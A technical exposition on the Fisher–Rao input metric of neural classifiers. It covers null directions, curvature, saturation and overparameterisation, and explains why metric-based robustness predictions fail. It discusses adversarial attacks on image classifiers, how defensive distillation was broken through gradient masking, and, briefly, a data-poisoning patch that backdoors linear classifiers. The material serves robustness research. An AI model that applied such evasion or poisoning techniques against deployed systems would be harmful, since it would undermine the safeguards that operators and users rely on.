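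The differential equation for geodesics has the same problem. Finding how a path must turn, given its position and velocity, requires solving a linear system whose matrix is G. When G is singular, adding any null vector to a solution gives another solution. Without a further rule, "the geodesic that leaves x in direction v" therefore has no definite meaning, although Tron and colleagues use such geodesics to define an optimal attack.

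Martino and Tschiatschek compute the geodesic from the network's prediction to the uniform distribution on the simplex, where the shortest path is unique. They place evenly spaced target outputs along it and search for inputs that produce each one. They penalize the Euclidean length of each input step because many steps would change the output equally well. Without the smoothing terms they use for images, this penalty selects a purely transverse step. They acknowledge that the resulting input path depends on how the input is represented, and that its final output may not reach the uniform distribution.

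The pseudodistance between two inputs can also be larger than the Fisher–Rao distance between their outputs. For example, suppose a classifier has a single input x and logits x² and 0. The inputs 1 and −1 have identical outputs, so the Fisher–Rao distance is zero, but the pseudodistance is positive because every path between them passes through 0, where the output is different. The distance guarantee uses the shortest route on the simplex, even if no path between the inputs maps to it, so the guarantee is sound but sometimes loose.

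### The same curvature for every full-rank network

Sectional curvature measures how far distances depart from plane geometry. Two independent directions at a point define a small two-dimensional surface, made up of the geodesics that leave the point in all combinations of the two. The points at distance r along these geodesics form a circle. In a plane, its circumference is 2πr. Positive curvature makes it shorter and negative curvature makes it longer. On a sphere of radius 2, a circle of radius 1 has a circumference of 6.02 instead of 6.28.

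A sphere of radius R has sectional curvature 1/R² at every point and for every pair of directions. *The analytic dually flat space of the mixture family* (2021) notes that this is 1/4 for the simplex. With two classes, the simplex is a curve, which has no intrinsic curvature because straightening it changes no lengths along it.

The curvature of 1/4 carries over to the input space. Suppose that G has full rank, C − 1, at every input near x. Take a (C − 1)-dimensional surface through x with no null directions, such as the flat plane spanned by the transverse directions at x. The network maps this surface to the simplex, which has the same dimension. Because the surface has no null directions, the derivative of this map is invertible, so the map is one-to-one near x by the inverse function theorem. It also preserves lengths, because G defines the length of a step as the length of its image.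 Near x, the surface measured with G therefore has the same geometry as a piece of the simplex, and its sectional curvature is 1/4 whether or not the network is trained or robust.

This matters for attempts to learn about a network from its curvature tensor, the array of numbers that contains all the sectional curvatures. *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds* derives a long formula for this tensor on the flat sheets of a ReLU network, using only the network's first derivatives, and leaves inspecting the values to future work. Wherever the rank is full, the sectional curvatures will all be 1/4. The tensor's entries will still vary between networks, because the formula expresses them relative to the gradients ∇pᵢ, whose lengths and angles vary. But the lengths and angles that G assigns to these gradients determine every entry, so the entries add no information beyond G.

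### What changes at lower rank

If the rank is below C − 1, the network's outputs near p(x) fill only a thinner surface inside the simplex. How that surface bends depends on the network, and so does its intrinsic curvature. Take four classes with logits x₁ + x₂, x₁, x₂ and 0. The probabilities are then the products that arise from two independent yes-or-no questions, with "yes" probabilities a and b that depend on x₁ and x₂ respectively. The matrix is

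G = [a(1−a) 0; 0 b(1−b)]

The length scale along each input axis doesn't depend on the other input, so rescaling the axes separately gives the ordinary metric of a plane, which has curvature 0. With the logits x₁, x₂, x₂ and 0, the rank is also 2, but the outputs lie on a two-dimensional sphere of radius 2, so the curvature is again 1/4.

A narrow hidden layer can cause low rank, but the MNIST networks that Tron and Fioresi checked had full rank.

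Low rank can also make the distance guarantee looser. With three classes and logits x, 0 and −x, the distance D at x = 1 is 0.46, and the guaranteed distance to the boundary is 0.56. But the outputs can move only along one curve, and its length from the starting point to the tie at x = 0 is 0.76. Using this length instead of D raises the guaranteed distance to 0.93, close to the true value of 1.

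### How leaves bend in Euclidean space

A sheet of paper rolled into a tube still has zero intrinsic curvature, because distances along the paper have not changed. Its bending in the surrounding space is its extrinsic curvature. For a full-rank network, the informative quantity is the extrinsic curvature of the leaves in the Euclidean input space.

Suppose two classifiers both have a logit of 0 for class 2, while the logit for class 1 is x₁ in the first and x₁ + 5x₂² in the second. At the origin they have the same output, the same G, and the same null direction, (0, 1). The leaf through the origin is a straight line for the first classifier and a parabola for the second. A step of 0.5 from the origin along the null direction leaves the first classifier's output at (0.5, 0.5) but changes the second's to (0.78, 0.22). This difference comes from the second derivatives of the logits and can't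 be detected from G at the origin or from the intrinsic curvature.

Suppose a leaf bends along a null direction like a circle of radius 1/κ. A straight step of length t in that direction ends about ½κt² away from the leaf, so the output moves by a Fisher–Rao distance of at most about ½κt²√λ_max. Doubling the step quadruples this bound. Like λ_max, κ depends on the units of the input.

Tron and colleagues do not distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic curvature. They use the intrinsic curvature tensor to derive a correction for a two-step attack. Their XOR network has only two classes, so this tensor is zero. For that network they plot an extrinsic quantity, the angle by which the normal to a leaf turns over a transverse step of 10⁻⁶. This angle is largest near the centre of the square and on the diagonals.

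This angle measures how the transverse curves bend, which is relevant to an attacker who follows the steepest change in the output, but it does not measure how the leaves bend. For example, when the leaves are circles around the origin, the transverse curves are straight rays and the angle is zero everywhere, yet a straight step along a null direction still moves off the circle.

Leaves in ReLU networks bend only at the kinks, so derivatives do not capture the bending, and every formula for the extrinsic curvature gives zero inside a linear region. For example, in the network with hidden units ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂ − 1), the leaf through (0.5, 0.5) turns by 63 degrees at the first kink.

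## Simple models in which the prediction fails

The prediction fails for a few classifiers small enough to work out by hand. In the first, the nearest misclassified input lies almost exactly along a null direction. In another, λ_max shrinks more than 200,000-fold although the classifier makes the same decision for every input.

### A null direction that leads to the nearest boundary

Suppose a classifier has two inputs and two classes. The logit of class 2 is always 0, and the logit of class 1 is

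f(x) = 2 + x₁ − (κ/2)x₂²

The number κ sets how sharply f bends as x₂ changes. At the origin, f has zero slope along x₂, so (0, 1) is a null direction for every κ. Class 1 has probability p = 0.88 there, and the only non-zero eigenvalue of G is p(1−p) = 0.105, with eigenvector (1, 0).

A small change Δ in f produces a divergence of about ½p(1−p)Δ². Decreasing x₁ by t lowers f by t, so the divergence grows as the square of the step. Moving t along x₂ lowers f by κt²/2, which gives

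KL ≈ p(1−p)κ²t⁴/8

Halving a step along x₂ therefore divides the divergence by 16 instead of 4. The divergence also scales as the fourth power of the step size along a null direction v in any smooth network. A step tv changes all the logits by the same amount to first order, and changes the k-th logit by about a further ½t²hₖ, where hₖ is that logit's second derivative along v. The divergence is about t⁴/8 times the variance of the hₖ across classes, with each class weighted by its probability.

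With κ = 4, a step of 0.1 produces a divergence of 0.00054 along x₁ and 0.000021 along x₂, about 25 times less. The two directions have the same effect at a step of 0.5, which lowers f by 0.5. For larger steps, the null direction x₂ has the larger effect. The class flips at a distance of 1 along x₂, but only at 2 along x₁. An attacker limited to a Euclidean distance of 1.5 could therefore change the class by moving only along x₂, but not by moving only along x₁.

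The nearest boundary points, (−0.25, ±0.94), are slightly closer still, at 0.97 from the origin. The shortest attack moves the input from the origin to one of these points, and about 93% of its squared length lies in the null direction.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the error of the quadratic formula is small enough to ignore in practice. For ResNet-18, a standard image network, they report an error of 0.00068 on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255 per input value, which they divide by λ_max to get 0.00088. The same ratio is only 0.0002 for the step of 0.1 along x₂. But the formula predicts no divergence for that step, so the error is the entire change in the output, and a step ten times as long flips the class.

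### How much curvature is enough

Now let f be the difference between the top two logits of any classifier, with margin m and gradient g at the input. If f falls in a straight line against its gradient, the class flips at a distance of m/‖g‖. If f curves downwards along a null direction with second derivative −κ, the class flips there at √(2m/κ). The null direction is the shorter route when

κ > 2‖g‖²/m

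For the classifier above, this threshold is 1. If an attacker can combine the two directions, the shortest attack has a null component once κ exceeds ‖g‖²/m, which is half the threshold.

A larger margin lowers the threshold, because doubling m doubles the distance against the gradient but multiplies the distance along the null direction by only about 1.41. Null directions therefore matter most, compared with transverse ones, at inputs where the margin is large and the slope is gentle, which are the inputs that look safest from the first derivatives alone.

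Multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change the condition, since κ, ‖g‖ and m all scale by the same factor. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) wanted a measure of nonlinearity with the same property. They divide the norm of the loss's Hessian (its matrix of second derivatives) by the norm of its gradient, and call the ratio normalised curvature. The corresponding ratio for f along the null direction is κ/‖g‖. The null route is shorter when this ratio times the straight-line distance m/‖g‖ is more than 2.

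*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) proves bounds on the length of the shortest attack when the loss is a quadratic function of the input. The lower bound depends on the size of the gradient, the largest curvature and how far the loss is below the misclassification threshold. The upper bound is the distance to the threshold along the direction of largest curvature. For −f in the example, the lower bound is 0.78 and the upper bound is 1, which is exactly the length of the null step. The true length of the shortest attack is 0.97.

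They also measured how closely the direction of largest curvature matches the gradient in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The average cosine was 0.43, rising to 0.90 after further training on adversarial examples. They describe this as good alignment, since the cosine for two random directions would be about 0.02. But at a cosine of 0.43, about 82% of the squared length of the high-curvature direction is perpendicular to the gradient. They do not separate this remainder into null directions and the eight non-null directions perpendicular to the gradient, so their measurements show only that the failure is possible in a real network, not that it occurs.

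Comparing weak and strong attacks gives further evidence of curvature. If a two-class model's logits were linear over the range of an attack, a single step based on the gradient would be the best possible attack. With a limit of 4/255 per input value, a single step left the original ResNet-18 correct on 38.0% of images, while an attack that recomputed the gradient over 20 smaller steps left it correct on 0.2%. After adversarial fine-tuning, the two figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then trained a network with a penalty on curvature instead of adversarial examples. Under a 20-step attack with a limit of 8/255, its accuracy was 36.3%, compared with 0.0% for ordinary training, but accuracy on clean images fell from 94.9% to 81.2%.

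Measuring curvature only at the input isn't enough for a guarantee, because curvature can change from point to point. The theorem in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) uses the Hessian of the margin throughout a ball around the input.

### The same failure at a kink

A ReLU network can fail in the same way even though its logits have no curvature inside a linear region. Replace the curved term with a hidden unit:

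f(x) = 2 + x₁ − 4·ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)

The output is exactly constant along x₂ from the origin to x₂ = 0.5. The unit then switches on, and f falls with slope −4, reaching zero at x₂ = 1.

| Length of step | f after decreasing x₁ (both models) | f after increasing x₂ (curved, κ = 4) | f after increasing x₂ (ReLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −6 | −4 |

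In general, if the kink is at distance b along a null direction and f falls with slope s beyond it, the class changes at distance b + m/s. This is shorter than the distance along the gradient when b + m/s is less than m/‖g‖.

At the origin, this network has the same derivatives of every order as the linear classifier with f = 2 + x₁, whose output does not depend on x₂, so no calculation based only on derivatives at the origin can distinguish the two. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues face this problem when they measure curvature in ReLU networks, so they compare the gradients at two inputs a finite distance apart, which includes any kinks in between in their estimate.

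### Confidence shrinks the metric without moving the boundary

The next failure occurs even in a linear classifier. Let the logits be ax₁ and 0, where a is a positive constant, and take the input x₁ = 1. The decision boundary is at x₁ = 0 for every a, so the input is always exactly 1 away from it. Changing a changes no decision anywhere, only the confidence. The largest eigenvalue is

λ_max = a²p(1−p)

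The factor a² comes from the steeper logits, and the factor p(1−p) comes from B. For large a, p(1−p) is close to e^(−a), which shrinks much faster than a² grows.

| a | Confidence at x₁ = 1 | λ_max at x₁ = 1 | λ_max at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.25 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0045 | 25 |
| 20 | 0.999999998 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 100 |

λ_max first rises, peaking at a confidence of about 92%, and then collapses. This is saturation. At a = 20, the quadratic formula predicts a divergence of 4 × 10⁻⁷ for a step to the boundary, but the true value is 0.69, more than a million times larger. Dividing the Fisher–Rao distance to a tie by √λ_max at the input would put the boundary about 1,700 units away.

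Zhang and colleagues derive the same effect for confident predictions in general: λ_max ≈ e^(−m)‖∇m‖², where m is the logit margin. If ∇m stays the same, every additional 2.3 of margin reduces λ_max tenfold. This undermines their interpretation of a small metric at a confident prediction as a sign of a "stable and robust region", because the linear classifier is exactly as robust with a = 20 as with a = 1.

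Ordinary training encourages saturation. The usual loss for a correctly labelled input in this classifier is log(1 + e^(−a)), which falls from 0.31 at a = 1 to 0.00005 at a = 10. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss by scaling up the logits even after the classifier labels every training input correctly. Grementieri and Fioresi expected the trace of G to fall during training because a small perturbation should not influence a fully trained model's prediction. Growing confidence would also make the trace fall, even if the decision boundary did not move.

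In *The Latent Information Geometry of Jet Classification*, Kuntz, Plehn and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a classifier of handwritten digits, which they used to test their methods before studying particle jets. They compressed each image to two numbers and computed the Fisher metric on those numbers. The metric was large along the decision boundaries and small inside the classes. One path that stayed within a class was much shorter in Fisher–Rao distance than in Euclidean distance. They measured the metric on the compressed representation rather than on pixels, but the linear classifier behaves the same way on its raw input. We should therefore expect a small metric at any confident prediction, whether the boundary is near or far.

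Multiplying all the logits by a doesn't change the exact null directions, because it also multiplies the logits' rates of change by a, so rates that were equal stay equal. But it can change which directions count as nearly null. If one treats every eigenvalue below 10⁻⁶ as zero, then at a = 20 the direction straight to the boundary counts as null. Rounding can have the same effect, because a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds p to exactly 1 and then computes p(1−p) as zero.

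Comparing each eigenvalue with λ_max instead of with a fixed cut-off doesn't solve the problem when there are three or more classes. With logits 0, a(x₁ − 1) and a(x₂ − 1.5), the boundary with class 2 is 1 away from the origin along x₁, and the boundary with class 3 is 1.5 away along x₂. At a = 20, the eigenvalue for x₂ at the origin is about 22,000 times smaller than the one for x₁, although the boundary along x₂ is only 1.5 times as far away.

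### Defensive distillation

In 2015 and 2016, saturation made a well-known defence look much stronger than it was. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained one network with its logits divided by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. They used its output probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same design, also at temperature T. They then set the temperature back to 1 to classify images with the second network.

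They attacked the networks by making large changes to at most 112 input values, aiming for each of the nine wrong classes on each of 100 images. With T = 100, the fooling rate, which is the share of these 900 attempts that succeeded, fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The gradients of the output also shrank. On CIFAR-10, their average size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images, up from 8. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence that the network had become smoother and less sensitive. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign attack, which shifts every input value by the same amount.

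The linear classifier suggests a different explanation. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger, so removing the division after training is like setting a = 100 in the linear classifier. The gradient of the probability at x₁ = 1 is then about 4 × 10⁻⁴², but the decision boundary is still a distance of 1 away.

Within the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke the defence in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* by reducing the inputs to the softmax and making two other small changes to a standard attack. On MNIST, the modified attack reached its target class for 96.4% of images while changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels.

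Carlini and Wagner confirmed the mechanism in a longer paper that August, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Distillation at T = 100 raised the average sum of the absolute logits from 5.8 to 482. The gradients of the probabilities were so small that they usually rounded to zero. Attacks based on differences between logits avoided this problem and succeeded on every image tested, under each of three measures of perturbation size.

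Distillation moved the boundary a little in these tests. The average Euclidean distance to a randomly chosen target class rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. But when Carlini and Wagner varied the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST, it was almost uncorrelated with the distance (−0.05). The fast gradient sign attack still failed after they divided the logits by T, for reasons they could not explain, so rounding does not account for every failed attack. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original defence and proposes a modified version.

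Researchers call this kind of failure gradient masking. The defence removes the gradients that attacks rely on but leaves the misclassified inputs in place. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of them completely and one partially. The causes of masking included vanishing gradients, steps that cannot be differentiated and random changes to the input.

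Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs. For example, random search may find misclassified inputs where gradient attacks find none, or an attack with no limit on perturbation size may still sometimes fail. They caution that the list may not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) later showed that passing such a checklist does not prove that a defence is sound.

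Gradient masking makes a direction look null when it is not. G is built from gradients of log-probabilities, so the saturation that defeats a naive attack can also make G tiny. In the linear classifier, dividing the logit margin by the length of its gradient avoids this problem, because the ratio equals the true distance to the decision boundary, which is 1 for every a. In other networks, the ratio can still be inaccurate because it doesn't account for curvature or kinks.

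### When each pixel has its own limit

Even in a linear model, the best attack can have a large null component. The top eigenvector of G is the direction that maximizes the metric for a step of fixed Euclidean length, but many attacks instead limit the change to each input value. Let f be the logit difference of a linear two-class model with d inputs, and let g be its gradient. If no input value may change by more than ε, the best attack changes each value by ε in the direction that lowers f. This is the fast gradient sign step, −ε·sign(g), and it lowers f by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries.

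The only transverse direction in this model is g itself. The squared length of the step is ε²d, and the squared length of its component along g is ε²‖g‖₁²/‖g‖². The transverse share is therefore

‖g‖₁²/(d‖g‖²)

If the entries of g come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π) and their average square is σ². For large d, the transverse share is then 2/π, or about 64%, so about 36% of the squared length lies in null directions. This null share depends on how much the entries of g vary in absolute value. It is zero if they all have the same absolute value, and 50% if they follow a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values than a Gaussian.

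The null component does not change f, but it keeps the perturbation within the limit. The earlier logistic classifier, with logits 2x₁ + x₂ and 0, has a margin of 1.386 at the input (0.5, 0.386). If each input can change by at most 0.462, lowering both by that amount reaches the boundary, since 3 × 0.462 = 1.386. Removing the null component leaves the step (−0.554, −0.277), which has the same effect on the logits but exceeds the limit on x₁. Scaled down to respect the limit, this transverse step lowers the first logit by only 1.155, and the class does not change.

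The null component thus shifts some of the change from the steepest inputs, which would otherwise exceed their limits, to inputs still below theirs. The attacker incurs no penalty for this, since each input may be changed by its full allowance. For a Gaussian gradient with 3,072 entries, a purely transverse step within the same limits would lower f only about a third as much as the sign step.

Under a Euclidean budget, the null component would be a waste, and the sign step would achieve only 80% of the effect of a step of equal length along the gradient. If the budget limits the number of input values that may change, even more of the attack is null:

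| What the budget limits | Best attack on the linear model | Null share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | Step against the gradient | 0% |
| Change to each value | Equal change to every value | 36% |
| Number of values changed (112 of 3,072), with equal changes | Change to the 112 steepest values | 78% |

The percentages assume Gaussian gradient entries. Grementieri and Fioresi note that the sign step generally leaves the transverse space, and so moves the image off what they call the data leaf. In the linear model, the part of the step that leaves the leaf does not help change the class. The size of an attack's null component is therefore not evidence that null directions can change the output. Testing that would require applying the null component by itself and checking whether the output changes.

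The choice of norm also affects comparisons between networks. Take two linear classifiers with 3,072 inputs, each with a margin of 2 and a gradient of Euclidean length 1. The first depends on a single input value, and the second gives equal weight to all of them. Both have the same λ_max and a Euclidean distance to the boundary of 2. But to change the first classifier's decision, an attacker must shift the one value it uses by 2, which is impossible if brightness runs from 0 to 1. The second classifier's decision changes when every value shifts by 0.036, or about 9/255.

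## Overparameterised networks and directions the data never explore

The simple models above take the weights as given, but in practice training sets them. A network with more weights than it needs to fit its data can finish training with some of its random starting values unchanged, and these can make it sensitive to input changes that never occur in the data.

### Three kinds of null direction

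A null direction of the parameter Fisher matrix changes the weights without affecting the outputs on the data to first order, while a null direction of G changes the input. A data-flat direction is a direction in input space along which the training inputs do not vary, such as the brightness of a corner pixel that is black in every training image. It depends only on the data, not on the network.

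Take a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs and logits w·x and 0, and suppose the training inputs fill a 100-dimensional subspace.

| Kind of direction | What changes | Condition | Independent directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null for the parameter Fisher matrix | Weights | At right angles to every training input | 900 |
| Null for G | Input | At right angles to w | 999 |
| Data-flat | Input | At right angles to every training input | 900 |

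Weight directions and input directions are easy to confuse here because the weights and the input are both lists of 1,000 numbers, and the first and last rows have the same condition. But suppose u is at right angles to every training input. Adding u to the weights changes the logit of a training input x by u·x, which is zero, while adding u to the input changes the logit by w·u, which can be any number.

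### Why classical statistics assumes a full-rank matrix

Under the standard assumptions described by Sun and Nielsen (2019) in *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning*, a model is "regular" if different parameters always give different distributions and the parameter Fisher matrix is finite and has no zero eigenvalues. Much of classical theory depends on regularity. For example, the variance of an unbiased estimate of a parameter is at least 1 divided by the Fisher information, so if the information is zero, no amount of data of the same kind can determine the parameter. A common formula for model complexity contains the logarithm of the integral of the square root of the matrix's determinant, which is zero when the matrix is singular.

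Large networks violate the assumption by a wide margin. Sun and Nielsen prove that the parameter matrix has rank at most N(C − 1) for N training inputs, because each input adds at most C − 1. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10 classes, so the rank is at most 450,000. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so more than 10 million independent weight changes have no first-order effect on its outputs for the training set.

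Some of these changes don't affect the output for any input. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, so G stays the same everywhere. Other changes preserve the outputs only on the training inputs. In the linear classifier, adding u to w preserves every training output but changes G, because G = p(1−p)wwᵀ.

Sun and Nielsen use the singular directions to explain why a network with a huge number of weights can still be a simple model, meaning one that gives a short description of its data. Their argument covers only inputs from the data distribution, so it doesn't limit how the network responds to other inputs.

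### Weights that training never changes

Gradient descent on the linear classifier shows where the leftover weights come from. Write y = 1 for one class and y = −1 for the other. The usual loss on a training example is log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), and its gradient with respect to the weights is

−y x / (1 + exp(y w·x))

This is always a multiple of x, so every update is a combination of training inputs. The part of w at right angles to all of them, w⊥, therefore keeps its random initial value throughout training.

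Suppose each weight starts with a variance of 1/1,000, a common choice for 1,000 inputs. The 900 data-flat directions then give w⊥ a squared length of about 900/1,000 = 0.9, and so a length of about 0.95. Take an input of length 10 that the trained classifier gets right with a logit margin of 2. Moving the input against w⊥ lowers the margin by 0.95 per unit of distance, so the class flips at

2/0.95 ≈ 2.1

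That is about a fifth of the input's length, in a direction in which no two training inputs differ. If the trained part of w has a length of 0.4, an attacker who stays within the data subspace must move the input a distance of 5. The shortest attack overall has a length of 1.94, and 85% of its squared length lies outside the data subspace.

This classifier's output is sensitive to changes along w⊥, and G reflects this correctly. At the input in question, p(1−p) is 0.105, so G's value in that direction is 0.105 × 0.9 = 0.094. The mistake is to assume that a direction must be null for G because the data carry no information along it. Calling the null directions "noise directions", as Grementieri and Fioresi do, encourages this mistake.

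The assumption is nearly right if one only counts dimensions, since 899 of the 900 data-flat directions are null for G. A random data-flat perturbation has a cosine of about 1/30 with w⊥, so it would need a length of about 63 to flip the class. Testing with random noise would therefore miss the problem.

Real images are not perfectly flat in any large set of directions, but the argument still holds if they are nearly flat. If no training input has a component larger than s along some direction, one step with learning rate η on the average loss changes the weight in that direction by at most ηs. With η = 0.01 and s = 0.0001, 10,000 steps change the weight by at most 0.01, compared with a typical starting size of 0.03.

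### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

Dividing the initial weights by 10 also divides w⊥ by 10, so at the same margin the off-data distance to the boundary rises from 2.1 to 21. The boundary is then closer within the data subspace, where it passes through the origin and so is at most 10 from this input.

Weight decay, which adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, works more slowly. The data contribute no gradient to w⊥, so each step multiplies it by 1 − ηλ. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, w⊥ shrinks to 61% of its initial length after 10,000 steps and to 0.7% after 100,000. If the margin is still 2, the off-data distances are 3.5 and about 310.

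Starting a linear classifier at exactly zero would make every data-flat direction null. But in networks with hidden layers, all-zero weights stop the hidden units from learning, so it is hard to avoid starting with some random weight along those directions.

### Theorems for two-layer ReLU networks

In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) extended the argument to networks with one hidden layer. Their network has d inputs and m hidden units, and its training data lie in a subspace that leaves ℓ data-flat directions. Gradient descent trains the first layer, while the output weights stay fixed at ±1/√m. The gradient for each hidden unit's weights is again a multiple of the training input, so training never changes the components of those weights along the data-flat directions.

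The first theorem concerns the slope of the output at an input in the data subspace. If k hidden units are active there, the off-data part of the gradient almost certainly has a length of at least

√(kℓ/(2md))

With 1,000 inputs, 900 data-flat directions and half the units active, the slope is 0.47. If it stayed constant, a margin of 2 would fall to zero within a distance of 4.2. But hidden units switch on and off along the way, so a steep slope does not prove that a misclassified input exists.

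A second theorem deals with the switching by using a perturbation z that adds up the off-data weights of all units that push the output down and subtracts those of all units that push it up. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so each unit responds mainly to its own contribution to z. The units that push the output down therefore become more active and the others less active. The direction of z does not depend on the input, so the same direction, with its sign reversed for the other class, flips the classification of every input in the data subspace that has enough active units of the right kind.

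The theorem requires a strong assumption, ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)log(m²d), which Melamed and colleagues call a technical limitation of their proof. With 1,000 inputs and 900 data-flat directions, it allows at most three hidden units. The guaranteed perturbation size is also loose. With a margin of 2 and a quarter of the units active and moving the output in the required direction, it is about 95, compared with a length of 10 for the input itself. The theorem is more informative about how the flipping distance grows with d. If the share of data-flat directions stays fixed, this distance grows at most like a power of log d for inputs near the boundary, while the length of a typical input grows like √d.

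Experiments suggest that the effect also occurs in networks with more than three hidden units. Melamed and colleagues projected MNIST onto its 32 main directions of variation, so that the data did not vary at all in the other 752. They trained three-layer networks on the projected data and attacked 200 inputs. Shrinking the first layer's initial weights increased the perturbation needed for unrestricted attacks and for attacks confined to those 752 directions, but had almost no effect on attacks within the data subspace.

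### Does the effect survive long training?

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that this vulnerability comes from stopping training early. If training continues indefinitely on data that the network can separate, the weights grow without limit and their direction approaches a combination of training inputs, which has no off-data component.

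They write that the off-data weights converge to zero, but strictly, only those weights' share of the total does. In the linear classifier, w⊥ keeps its length of 0.95 while the margin grows, so the off-data boundary moves farther away. But the margin grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, so raising it from 2 to 20, which moves the boundary from 2.1 to 21, takes tens of millions of times as many steps. The objection is correct in the limit but matters little for training runs of ordinary length.

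Haldar and colleagues propose a second mechanism that, unlike the first, persists once training has converged. Their data form clusters. Within a cluster, inputs vary in only a few signal directions. Each cluster has its own random offset in the remaining directions, so the data vary in those directions across the whole dataset but not within a cluster. The network learns to use the offsets because they help to identify the cluster, and an attacker can then change the offset without changing the signal.

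For two-layer ReLU networks trained to convergence, they prove upper bounds on the size of such an attack. As the number of extra dimensions grows, the bound on the Euclidean size levels off, while the bound on the largest change to any input value goes to zero. The second bound shrinks partly because a perturbation of fixed Euclidean length can spread over more values. The assumptions are also demanding. With two clusters, the offsets need a squared length of nearly 2,900 but must not exceed the order of the number of signal dimensions. This suggests thousands of signal dimensions or more, whereas their estimates of the local dimension of CIFAR-10 range from 9 to 32.

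One experiment added a uniform grey border to MNIST images, which adds input dimensions without changing the distance between any two images. Networks trained on images with wider borders failed under smaller Euclidean perturbations, until the effect levelled off. This supports the general claim that unused dimensions reduce robustness, but it isn't specific evidence for the cluster mechanism, because the border is the same for every class and contains no offsets to learn. Leftover initial weights could produce the same pattern, although in simulations smaller initial weights and weight decay helped only slightly.

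They also trained ResNet-18 to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions. The estimated dimension of the data barely changed between 64-by-64 and 320-by-320 pixels, but the larger images were easier to attack. The attack limited the change to each value, and the 320-by-320 images have 25 times as many values as the 64-by-64 ones, so the same limit allowed a Euclidean change five times as large. The larger images may have been easier to attack because of this larger budget, the extra data-flat directions, or both.

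Testing whether attacks transfer between networks could help distinguish leftover weights from learned offsets. Two linear classifiers with independent initial weights have nearly perpendicular off-data parts, with a cosine of about 1/30, so the perturbation of length 2.1 that flips the first classifier's output changes the second's logit by about 0.07. Learned offsets come from the data, so networks trained on the same data should share them. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) attributes failures of transfer to off-manifold components that exploit artefacts of the attacked network, which fits leftover weights better than learned offsets.

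### What the data leave undetermined

Outputs on the data do not determine G even at the data points. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) restates a theorem that Anders and colleagues proved in 2020. For any smooth surface of lower dimension than the input space, and any choice of slopes at right angles to it, there is a function that is zero on the surface and has those slopes there, provided the slopes come from gradients. Adding such a function to a logit leaves every output on the surface unchanged but can change G at every point of it. The simplest case is a linear classifier, where the added function is u·x.

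The theorem shows what is possible but doesn't establish what training produces. *How to track your tangent space* reports that the off-data slopes of trained networks are far from arbitrary and contain a good deal of information, because the architecture, the optimiser and any regularisation constrain them.

An attacker who can add training examples can set these slopes deliberately. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) proves this for linear classifiers with data in a subspace. The attacker takes some examples, adds a fixed patch at right angles to the clean data, and labels them all with a target class. With enough training data, the resulting classifier is accurate on clean inputs and assigns patched ones to the target class. The patch direction was data-flat before the attack, so the clean data do not constrain the classifier's weight along it.

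### Wide networks with random weights

Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, calculated how the eigenvalues of an input metric related to G behave in very wide networks with random weights. In its basic form, their metric measures changes in the raw outputs and is the average of JᵀJ over many inputs, whereas G is JᵀBJ at one input. As the width grows, the mean eigenvalue shrinks in proportion to 1/width, but the largest stays about the same size.

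The first half of this result follows mostly from the number of eigenvalues. For one output, the eigenvalues add up to the average squared length of the gradient, which hardly depends on width. In the theory, the number of inputs grows along with the hidden layers, so the same total is divided among more eigenvalues. Widening only the hidden layers of a CIFAR-10 network would still leave the total divided among 3,072 eigenvalues.

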